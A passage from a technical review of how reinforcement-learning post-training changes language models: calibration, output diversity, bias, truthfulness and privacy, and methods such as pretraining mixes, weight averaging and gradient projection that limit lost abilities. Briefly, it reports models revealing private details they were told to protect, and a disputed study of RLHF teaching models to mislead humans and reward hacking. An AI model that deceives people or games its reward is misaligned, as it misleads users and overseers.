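*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a more general theory, which predicts that models trained with the pretraining loss, including by SFT, will be calibrated if they can infer from a question which answers they are likely to give. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or training with verifiable rewards, but doesn't rule it out.

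Two papers compare SFT with reinforcement learning and reach different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning harms calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), SFT on Qwen3-4B produced well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO on the same data made calibration worse. The DPO result may partly reflect the training data, because the rejected response in every mathematics and trivia pair was an empty string, which can't teach a model which answers are doubtful. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO left the starting model's overconfidence almost unchanged. SFT reduced the ECE to about 7% on a common-sense test and 4% on a content-moderation test, but GRPO was about 3% more accurate on average. Unlike the SFT models, the GRPO models reasoned before answering. Both studies used tasks with known answers, so their rewards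 were probably verifiable, and neither is direct evidence about a reward model.

The largest recent measurement captures the combined effect of all post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, show how often an answer was wrong when the model's confidence was at least 95%. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on 5% or less of these answers.

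| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | ECE before | ECE after | Confident answers wrong, before (%) | Confident answers wrong, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 | 41.6 | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 | 37.9 | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 45.6 | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 | 47.6 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
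| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 | 43.4 | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7 | 23.5 |

Accuracy also changed, falling by 8 to 11 points. The confidence measure may also exaggerate the calibration problem. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so predictable wording raises it. A one-token answer with probability 0.3 has a confidence of 0.3, but the same token in a sentence with nine near-certain ones has a confidence of 0.89. A chat model that answers in stock sentences would therefore get a higher confidence score than the probabilities it assigns to the facts alone would justify.

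The prompt's formatting also affects overconfidence. Huang and colleagues removed the chat formatting from three instruction-tuned models and still found 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as in the base models. They conclude that changed parameters account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts suggest a smaller share, because only 51%, 15% and 34% of the increase in confident errors remained without the formatting.

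They also followed one Llama model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT narrowed the choice of first token, and DPO widened the gap between the top answer and the alternatives, even when the top answer was wrong. This comparison shows the effect of each stage separately, but PPO could behave differently from DPO because it is on-policy.

Overconfidence makes a model's probabilities less useful for deciding which answers to check. Asking the question several times and comparing the answers may not help. Disagreement between repeated answers predicted errors fairly well in the base models, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.51 in the instruction-tuned models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to what developers measure. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the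 same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score.

### Diversity and new inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied SFT separately from reinforcement learning with a learned reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on reference summaries and then with PPO against a reward model fitted to human preferences. They also used the same reward model for best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

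Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The researchers measured diversity in three ways:

- Wording: the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length.
- Meaning: one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
- Logic: how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other instead of implying each other.

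Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after PPO than after SFT, with no meaningful difference on the logical measure. Summaries of different posts also became less varied, though by a smaller amount, so the PPO model wrote somewhat similar text whatever the input. Best-of-16 summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the drop, and something about reinforcement learning must have contributed.

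PPO did improve the summaries, according to GPT-4, which compared them with reference summaries. Best-of-16 came first, PPO second and SFT third, both on Reddit posts and on news articles. None of the models had trained on news, and all three did worse on it by similar amounts. Human ratings cast some doubt on the news result. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while human raters preferred each 30% of the time.

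The benefit for new inputs was clearer in instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues used existing models trained on AlpacaFarm. PPO beat both alternatives, and its performance dropped much less than SFT's on requests with several linked steps, which were the test inputs least like the training data. They found no meaningful difference in output diversity between these models, though their measures work better for short outputs than long ones.

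Later results also depend on which kind of diversity is measured. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' requests using a learned reward. With GRPO, diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but diversity of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison isolates the effect of that stage.

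SFT also narrows a model's output. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) measured the perplexity of four models' own responses. Perplexity is lower when the words are more predictable to the model. For Llama-7B, it fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT and to 5.72 after PPO. Across the four models, SFT accounted for 40% to 92% of the combined fall from SFT and PPO.

Less variety in a model's responses is a drawback for fiction, brainstorming and any method that generates many attempts and keeps the best. Developers often intend it when a question has one right answer, or when the lost responses are rude or incoherent.

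### Why the objective favours a few answers

The KL-penalised optimum explains much of the narrowing. GX-Chen and colleagues compare two responses under it. Writing r₁ and r₂ for their rewards,

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}$$

A small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability when β is small. Suppose two summaries are equally likely before reinforcement learning and receive rewards of 2.1 and 2.0. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the higher-reward summary becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.001, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

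That 0.1 gap in reward may reflect only a slight preference among people. Under the logistic formula used to train the reward model, it predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring summary only 52.5% of the time, yet the optimal policy strongly prefers that summary.

Verifiable rewards give every correct answer the same score, so the second term vanishes and correct answers keep their starting proportions relative to one another, whatever the value of β. In practice, the model can stop giving some correct answers altogether. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for producing either 1 or 2. With the standard objective, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured.

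The equation for competing response patterns in the Alice and Bob experiment suggests why. If two answers earn a reward of 1, have probabilities w₁ and w₂, and the average reward is r̄, the gap between their underlying scores grows at the rate

$$\frac{d(\eta_1-\eta_2)}{dt} = (w_1-w_2)(1-\bar r)$$

While the model still makes mistakes, r̄ is below 1 and the commoner correct answer pulls further ahead.

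Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward without a KL penalty inevitably collapses the distribution, so the penalty itself is not the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

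Kirk and colleagues tried penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher ones gave less varied summaries of each post, and generally worse ones. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, at least when rewards differ. The theory describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach, but nobody has shown that this explains the result.

### Predicting what people do

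Researchers sometimes use language models in place of people in economic and social experiments, which requires a model to predict choices that people make but might not approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and an "aligned" model from the same developer, on 10,050 human decisions. The aligned models had typically been trained with both SFT and preference optimisation, so the study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or of the type of reward.

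The decisions came from games with several rounds, in which people divided money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price, or chose between cooperating and defecting. The researchers gave each model the history of the game and recorded its probabilities for the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". The model whose probabilities correlated more closely with what people did won the pair. The table shows how many pairs each side won.

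| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games with several rounds, base models won 213 comparisons to 22. They still won about five to one when both models in a pair received the same prompt format. The researchers excluded about half of the possible comparisons because a model put too little probability on the available choices or neither model predicted well. Base models also won with other cut-offs.

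Aligned models did better than base models when there was no history to follow. They did better in the one-shot games and lotteries, and also in the first round of bargaining (61 wins to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models won bargaining by 82 to 4, negotiation by 56 to 1 and persuasion by 31 to 8.

Shapira and colleagues explain this as a shift towards how people ought to behave. In the one-shot games, human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The aligned models' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than the base models' did, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.28. In games with several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favours, and annotators may not reward such responses.

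The researchers reasonably argue that a general loss of ability would have made aligned models worse everywhere, but a narrower loss could produce the same pattern. If post-training made models worse at using a long history of play, they would do well in the first round and fall behind later. Overconfidence could also contribute, because predictions pushed towards 0 or 1 usually correlate less well with choices that could have gone either way.

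Developers who want an assistant that recommends fair dealing intend to shift it towards approved behaviour, but that shift is a drawback for a researcher who uses the assistant to simulate voters or customers.

### Bias, ethics, truthfulness and privacy

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether training on general preferences makes models more trustworthy. They fine-tuned Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then applied PPO and DPO separately to each resulting SFT model. PPO used a learned reward from a 6-billion-parameter model that ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers tested the models at every stage, so we can separate the effect of PPO from that of SFT.

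The table gives average changes from the pretrained models, across all four models and both methods. The percentages are relative to the original scores.

| Aspect | Measure | Change | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Highest toxicity score among five continuations of a prompt | Negligible | Small rise in SFT, then a small fall |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agrees with | Up 150%, from below 0.4 to above 0.8 | SFT |
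| Ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions the model fails to call wrong | Down 31%, from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals private details it was told to protect | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |

Only the ethics result is a clear improvement, and it may have the same cause as the worst result, which is on stereotypes. The stereotype test asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and "yes" counts against it. The ethics test asks whether an action is morally wrong, and "yes" is always correct because the researchers included only wrong actions. A model that simply learned to say "yes" more often would get worse on stereotypes and better on ethics. Li and colleagues attribute the stereotype result to a habit of agreeing with users. Adding harmless actions to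 the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at moral judgement.

The toxicity result reflects the preference data, in which 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones were highly toxic. SFT imitates the preferred responses, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO also learn from how the preferred and rejected responses differ.

The fall in truthfulness contrasts with the results for InstructGPT and GPT-4, which both improved on TruthfulQA after RLHF. InstructGPT's result may differ because OpenAI told its contractors to consider truthfulness, but the studies also used different models and question formats.

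Reinforcement learning probably causes most of the loss of privacy. In this test, the user gives the model someone's phone number or other personal details, tells it to keep them private, and then asks for them. The preference data encourages the model to be helpful by following the user's latest request, but following it here means failing the test.

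## Which methods limit the loss, and what do they cost?

Most methods for protecting general abilities limit how much training changes the model, which can also limit how well it learns what the training was meant to teach. A better score on benchmarks of general ability therefore isn't enough to show that a method works.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's win rate by 20 points and lowers its reading score from 60 to 50. Adding a penalty brings the reading score back to 56 but cuts the gain in win rate to 10 points. The penalty is worse than stopping the original run earlier if doing so would have given the same 10-point gain with a reading score of 57.

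A fair comparison of the methods below uses trade-off curves, which plot general performance against in-distribution gain over many checkpoints or settings. Each method has a setting that controls its strength, and varying that setting produces its curve. The better method has the higher general score at the same gain. Early stopping is a natural baseline because it needs no new technique.

### Mixing in pretraining text

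OpenAI's name for the final InstructGPT models, which kept training on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, was PPO-ptx. Their objective keeps the reward and the KL penalty and adds one term:

$$\gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The new term is the average log-probability that the policy gives to text from GPT-3's pretraining data, multiplied by a weight γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8. At that weight, a change that lowers the average log-probability by 0.01 reduces the training objective by about 0.28, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least that much.

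For every response the model wrote in training, OpenAI also trained it on eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time. With four examples per response, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during the run. Preliminary experiments suggested that people liked the answers more with 32, but training took several times as long.

The table shows how much of plain PPO's loss this recovered at 175 billion parameters. The three score columns are for zero-shot prompts, and the last column gives the share recovered when the prompts included worked examples. A share above 100% means PPO-ptx beat GPT-3.

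| Test | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss recovered, zero-shot | Loss recovered, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% | 101% |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 88% | 117% |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% | 76% |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% | 74% |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% | 191% |

DROP scores recovered far less when the prompt had no examples than when it included them. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the zero-shot loss on DROP came from the wording of the answers.

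In the smaller models, the benefit of adding pretraining text depends even more on whether the prompt includes examples. On SQuADv2 without examples, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 47.4 with plain PPO and 47.2 with PPO-ptx, so the pretraining text didn't help. With examples, it scored 52.3 with plain PPO and 63.8 with PPO-ptx, slightly above GPT-3's score.

Ouyang and colleagues chose the weight by trying a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Weights of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Higher weights also lowered the learned reward on held-out prompts, but contractors' ratings hardly changed, so the trade-off improved.

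PPO-ptx scored lower than plain PPO on some other benchmarks. At 175 billion parameters, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% with plain PPO to 68.9% with PPO-ptx. At 1.3 billion, it fell from 52.4% to 28.5%. This may be because pretraining text contains many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. At 175 billion parameters, the RTE score also fell, from 70.4% to 66.8%, when the prompt included no examples, but it rose when the prompt included them.

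The mix slows forgetting but doesn't stop it. When OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

Mixing in pretraining data doubles the training time for reinforcement learning, but this stage uses little computation compared with pretraining. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. If the mixing accounted for half of that 60, it added less than 1% to the computation needed to build the model from scratch. Access to the data is a bigger obstacle, because many developers start from a model whose pretraining data is not public.

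### Why a stronger KL penalty didn't repair the losses

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also tried the simpler remedy of raising the KL penalty, again with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and with no pretraining text. They raised the coefficient as high as 2.0, which is 100 times the default, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the learned reward fell substantially. The penalty here measured divergence from the pretrained GPT-3, and they report similar results when it measured divergence from the model that PPO started from.

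This seems to conflict with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. If less divergence means less forgetting, a penalty 100 times as strong should have reduced forgetting.

One likely reason is that the penalty applied only to customers' prompts, which were nearly all in English and mostly open-ended. At a coefficient of 2.0, the best policy on those prompts would differ little from the reference model, since a response with one extra unit of reward would become only e^(1/2), or about 1.65, times as likely relative to the others. At the default of 0.02, the factor would be e^50. But the policy could match GPT-3 closely on requests for stories and still behave differently when translating a French sentence. Supervised fine-tuning had also changed the model before reinforcement learning began, so the penalty had to undo some of those changes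 using only these prompts.

The penalty also averages over the trained model's responses, unlike Shenfeld and colleagues' measure. Suppose the starting model answers in one style half the time, and training eliminates that style. The penalty's KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69, which reduces the reward by about 0.014 at the default coefficient. The divergence by Shenfeld and colleagues' measure is infinite. The usual penalty therefore does little to prevent a model from completely losing a way of responding.

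OpenAI's experiment doesn't refute the link between divergence and forgetting, because Ouyang and colleagues report the coefficient and not the divergence that each run reached. It does suggest that measuring divergence on the right text matters more than penalising it heavily. In fact, the pretraining term can be read as a KL penalty on different data:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_{\text{pretrain}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi) = E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log D_{\text{pretrain}}(x)] - E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\phi(x)]$$

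The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so raising the log-probability of pretraining text lowers this divergence by the same amount. PPO-ptx penalises divergence on a broad sample of text, in the direction that is large when the policy gives common text a low probability.

### Averaging the weights

Model averaging takes the parameters from before and after reinforcement learning and mixes them:

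$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here θ₀ is the pre-RL checkpoint, θ is the trained model, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.60, averaging with α at 0.2 sets it to 0.52. The result is a single model of the original size that needs no further training.

Averaging the starting and trained models could keep most of the reward gain while avoiding most of the benchmark loss. Let α be the trained model's share of the average. Suppose the benchmark loss grows as α², because small changes near the starting point do little harm, and the reward gain grows as 2α − α², because it levels off near the trained model. The halfway model (α = 0.5) then keeps 75% of the gain and suffers 25% of the loss. Stopping training halfway could have the same effect, so experiments are needed to show whether averaging is better.

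*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared averaging with a range of other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, using a learned reward and mainly rejection sampling fine-tuning. The alternatives were:

- Early stopping after 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the ten rounds.
- Weight penalties, which charge the model for the absolute or squared change in its parameters.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, a rank of 16 leaves 128,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million.
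- Distillation, which penalises differences between the output probabilities of the trained model and the starting one.
- A moving average of the weights, maintained during training.

All of these methods reduced the benchmark losses but also lowered the reward. Averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly every alternative. In separate PPO runs with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger penalty prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging again gave a better trade-off.

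The comparison with replay, a method close to OpenAI's pretraining mix, was less one-sided. The researchers added up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. The researchers suggest that even this much text was a tiny sample of the 1.2 trillion tokens in OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so it may have given the model little practice in some abilities.

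The researchers tested the alternatives with a form of imitation, which limits these results. They first trained a model without any remedy and collected its highest-scoring responses along the way, then fine-tuned the starting checkpoint on those responses with each remedy added. The penalties, low-rank updates and replay might perform differently in PPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses.

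### Different averages for different layers

The researchers also found that the results depend on which layers they average. They divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and they report the same pattern for DPO and PPO.

Their explanation uses a simplified classifier. Suppose each of two models relies on n unreliable clues, and they have m of those clues in common. When the two tasks are the same, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with

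$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2n^2}{n+m}$$

clues. If both models use 20 clues and share none, the average performs as if it had 40. If they share 10, it performs as if it had about 27, and if they share all 20, averaging gains nothing. When the tasks have no answers in common, averaging doesn't help in this model either. The researchers argue that early layers do work that every task needs, such as representing words, so averaging should help most there. This fits their results, but the proof concerns a one-layer classifier, not a language model.

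They used the idea to build a layer-wise method. It gives each of the three blocks its own α, keeps the average α fixed, and searches for the values that make the RLHF model's high-reward responses most likely. With only three numbers to fit, about 2,000 responses are enough. The trade-off was better than with one α for the whole model. Using six or nine blocks raised the reward but lowered reading scores, probably because having more values to adjust let the method fit the reward too closely.

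The researchers also tried giving each of the 26 layers its own ratio, fitted to reading comprehension questions. That version did poorly on common sense, so a developer who tunes the average on one benchmark may get worse results on others.

The clearest numbers come from two released 7-billion-parameter chat models, both trained with DPO:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
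|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose slightly. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error for the difference between two win rates near 9% is up to 1.4 points, which is larger than either gain in win rate. It is safer to conclude that averaging recovered about a point of reading ability without a measurable loss in win rate.

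These models used an average α of 0.2, which the researchers recommend as a general setting. By their formula, that keeps only a fifth of the change from training, and it's surprising that so little would preserve the reward. The result would be easier to explain if 0.2 were the starting model's share. A developer would do better to try several values than to copy this one.

### When averaging fails

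Harmon and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion, that merging "does not reliably mitigate forgetting". They merged each of three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoint it started from, using both straight-line averages and interpolation along a curved path between the two sets of weights.

Merging Qwen2.5-Coder with the general Qwen2.5 model lowered performance even when the general model had only a small share. Merging OpenThinker3 with Qwen2.5 Instruct lowered performance far more, and the merged model often repeated words or phrases without ever giving an answer. Merging partly succeeded only with OpenThinker, an earlier reasoning model, which improved slightly overall but missed some questions it had answered correctly before.

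The number of merged checkpoints can't explain the disagreement. Harmon and colleagues suggest that two may be too few, since other work often merges eight or more, but the OpenLLaMA experiments also merged only two.

The way they counted forgetting explains part of this result. They mainly compare the merged model with the post-trained one, so a question that the model learned to answer in post-training and lost in the merge counts as forgotten. Counting question by question also makes any merge look worse. Suppose the models before and after training each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with 50 in common, so each answers 10 that the other misses. A merged model that keeps the 50 shared answers and 6 of each model's other 10 scores 62. That is higher than either model's score, but it still counts as forgetting 4 answers relative to each. The counting method doesn't explain the endless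 repetition, though, and the merged coding model also lost far more answers than it gained relative to the original Qwen2.5.

None of Harmon and colleagues' merges involved reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder came from further pretraining on a huge amount of code, and the OpenThinker models came from SFT on long examples of reasoning. Such training probably moves the weights much further than ten short rounds of RLHF. Harmon and colleagues also suspect that this distance was the problem.

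There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let f be any output of the network, such as the log-probability of a response, let δ be the total change in the weights, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of f. To second order,

$$f(\theta_0+\alpha\delta) \approx (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_0) + \alpha\, f(\theta_0+\delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The first two terms are a compromise between the two models' outputs. The last is an error present in neither model, and it grows with the square of the distance between their weights. When the weights are close, averaging them is nearly the same as averaging the outputs, but when they are far apart, the merged network may behave unlike either original model.

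Long answers could make such errors worse. Harmon and colleagues let models reason for up to 32,000 tokens, while the OpenLLaMA experiments limited responses to 196. If merging gave each token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, about 10% of 100-token responses would fail, compared with more than 99% of 5,000-token responses.

The best explanation available is how far the weights moved from the starting model, but neither paper reports that distance. Researchers could test this explanation by saving checkpoints throughout one long run and merging each with the starting model. If distance is the cause, merging should work for early checkpoints and start to fail for later ones.

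### Correcting each update during training

Averaging happens after training, so the model can't adapt to the mixture. Online merging optimisers, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, merge during training instead. Harmon and colleagues describe them as combining gradients from the SFT and RLHF models to raise the reward while preserving earlier skills. They didn't test these optimisers, so their negative result applies only to merging after training.

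Sun and colleagues propose a different correction, called gradient projection. It removes from each training step the part that would affect a chosen set of general abilities. They take a small set of examples for each ability and calculate the gradient g_ref of the model's loss on them. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) + g_{\text{ref}}\cdot\Delta\theta$$

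The loss stays the same, to a first approximation, if the change is at right angles to g_ref. The method therefore converts the reference gradients into perpendicular unit vectors u_j and subtracts the training gradient's component along each one:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j (g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

Suppose the model has two weights, the training gradient is (−3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0). An ordinary step moves the weights along (3, −4), and the change in the first weight raises the loss on the protected ability. The projected gradient is (0, 4), so the step doesn't change the first weight. Progress on the training objective is slower, because the first-order improvement is proportional to 16 instead of 25. Projection also removes helpful changes. If the training gradient were (3, 4), an ordinary step would improve the protected ability, and projection would prevent that improvement.

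All results come from SFT, DPO or both in sequence, on 10,000 examples of safety data. Sun and colleagues did not test the method with reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with SFT and then DPO, using several remedies. Higher scores on StrongReject and WildChat indicate a safer model. In the "general data" row, the training set also includes 10,000 ordinary preference examples.

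| Method | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| No remedy | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
| Merging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 1.6 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 69.9 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| General data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |

Projection restored almost all of the lost instruction following and kept nearly all of the safety gain. As in the OpenLLaMA experiments, merging recovered part of the loss but gave up part of the gain, which fits the idea that merging works when training has been brief. LoRA did the most damage, so training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee a smaller change in behaviour.

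Sun and colleagues report that the average gain over ten tests rises from 33.98% without a remedy to 42.74% with projection. The average uses relative changes, so tests with low starting scores affect it most. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points because its score rose from 0.5 without a remedy to 3.0 with projection, and the original model had scored only 3.3. The 12-point recovery on IFEval is better evidence for the method. The MMLU score was 1.5 points lower with projection than without a remedy.

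The results for Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed. Projection raised IFEval from 43.3 to 57.7, still well below the original 67.3, and the WildChat safety score dropped from 59.4 to 45.8.

The method mainly protects the capabilities the developer chooses to measure. In DPO runs, SimpleQA was 1.9 with only helpfulness examples and 3.2 with only truthfulness examples, but using only truthfulness examples gave a lower IFEval score than using both types. The protected directions also need to be recalculated as the model changes. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once, SimpleQA was no better than without the method, so they recalculated them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

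Projection might be harder to use with PPO or GRPO. Their gradients depend on the responses the policy samples, and on-policy runs often last many more steps, so small second-order errors would have more time to build up.

### What a developer gives up

| Method | Effect on the trained behaviour | Extra compute | Data or models needed | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Smaller gain | None; it saves some | None | Benchmark tests during training |
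| Stronger KL penalty | Large loss of reward at high settings | Little | Starting model | One setting |
| Pretraining mix | Little change in contractors' ratings | About twice the training time | Pretraining text | A second loss and its weight |
| Averaging | Smaller gain, depending on α | Almost none | Models from before and after | One setting, chosen after training |
| Layer-wise averaging | Smaller gain, with a better trade-off | A short fitting step | Both models and high-reward responses | One ratio for each block |
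| LoRA | Lower reward on OpenLLaMA | Fewer numbers to train | None | Choice of rank and layers |
| Gradient projection | Little change in safety on Qwen, some loss on Llama | 61% more time than plain SFT | A few hundred examples of each ability | Extra gradients every few steps |

Averaging is the easiest method to try, because the developer can decide on it after seeing which capabilities declined and can discard the merged model if it fails. The main work is testing each value of α. Averaging helps little if it reduces the gain from training as quickly as it reduces the loss.

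Mixing in pretraining data is the best-supported method for PPO with a learned reward, but the developer has to plan for it before training starts. Ordinary examples can replace the original pretraining text, but in Sun and colleagues' SFT runs, adding general data weakened the safety training and increased the training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes.

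Some developers instead change what the model trains on, as NVIDIA did when it left mathematics prompts out of RLHF. This requires no extra computation, but the model's mathematical skills then depend on a later training stage with a more reliable reward. Developers can also train the model again on its own past successes, though so far the benefits have been on the tasks being trained.

None of these studies tested the pretraining mix, averaging and gradient projection on the same PPO run, so we can't yet rank the three methods' trade-off curves.

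## How should results be reported so that the trade-off shows?

A report should state what a model gained from reinforcement learning, what it lost, and how uncertain both figures are. Reports often omit the uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can't tell whether a method prevented a loss or the test was too small to detect one.

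Much of the evidence on measurement comes from training with verifiable rewards or from compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run. The same statistical methods apply to learned rewards, though the errors may differ in size.

### The starting model and a control

The main comparison should be with the exact pre-RL checkpoint. Otherwise, readers may attribute to RL a loss that an earlier training stage caused. For example, much of InstructGPT's decline on DROP was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

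The starting checkpoint also needs a fair test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, some of which reported gains from random rewards or no external reward at all. Most of the papers reported scores for the starting models that were well below the official ones, so it was unclear how much the training had helped. A low baseline doesn't prove that a gain is false, because the same faulty test may have lowered the trained model's score too. But if the fault affects only the starting model, it exaggerates gains and hides losses. Running both models through the same evaluation code removes the problem.

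A compute-matched control starts from the same checkpoint as the RL-trained model and trains on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with the learned reward removed or replaced. A report should compare the RL-trained model with both the starting checkpoint, to measure the total change, and the control, to measure how much of that change is due to the reward. OpenAI's beneficial-trait study made only the comparison with the control.

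Publishing the training code lets other people check that the experiment tested what it was meant to. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and found major bugs that made the RLHF setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the other experiments, whose results may still hold.

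### The intended gain

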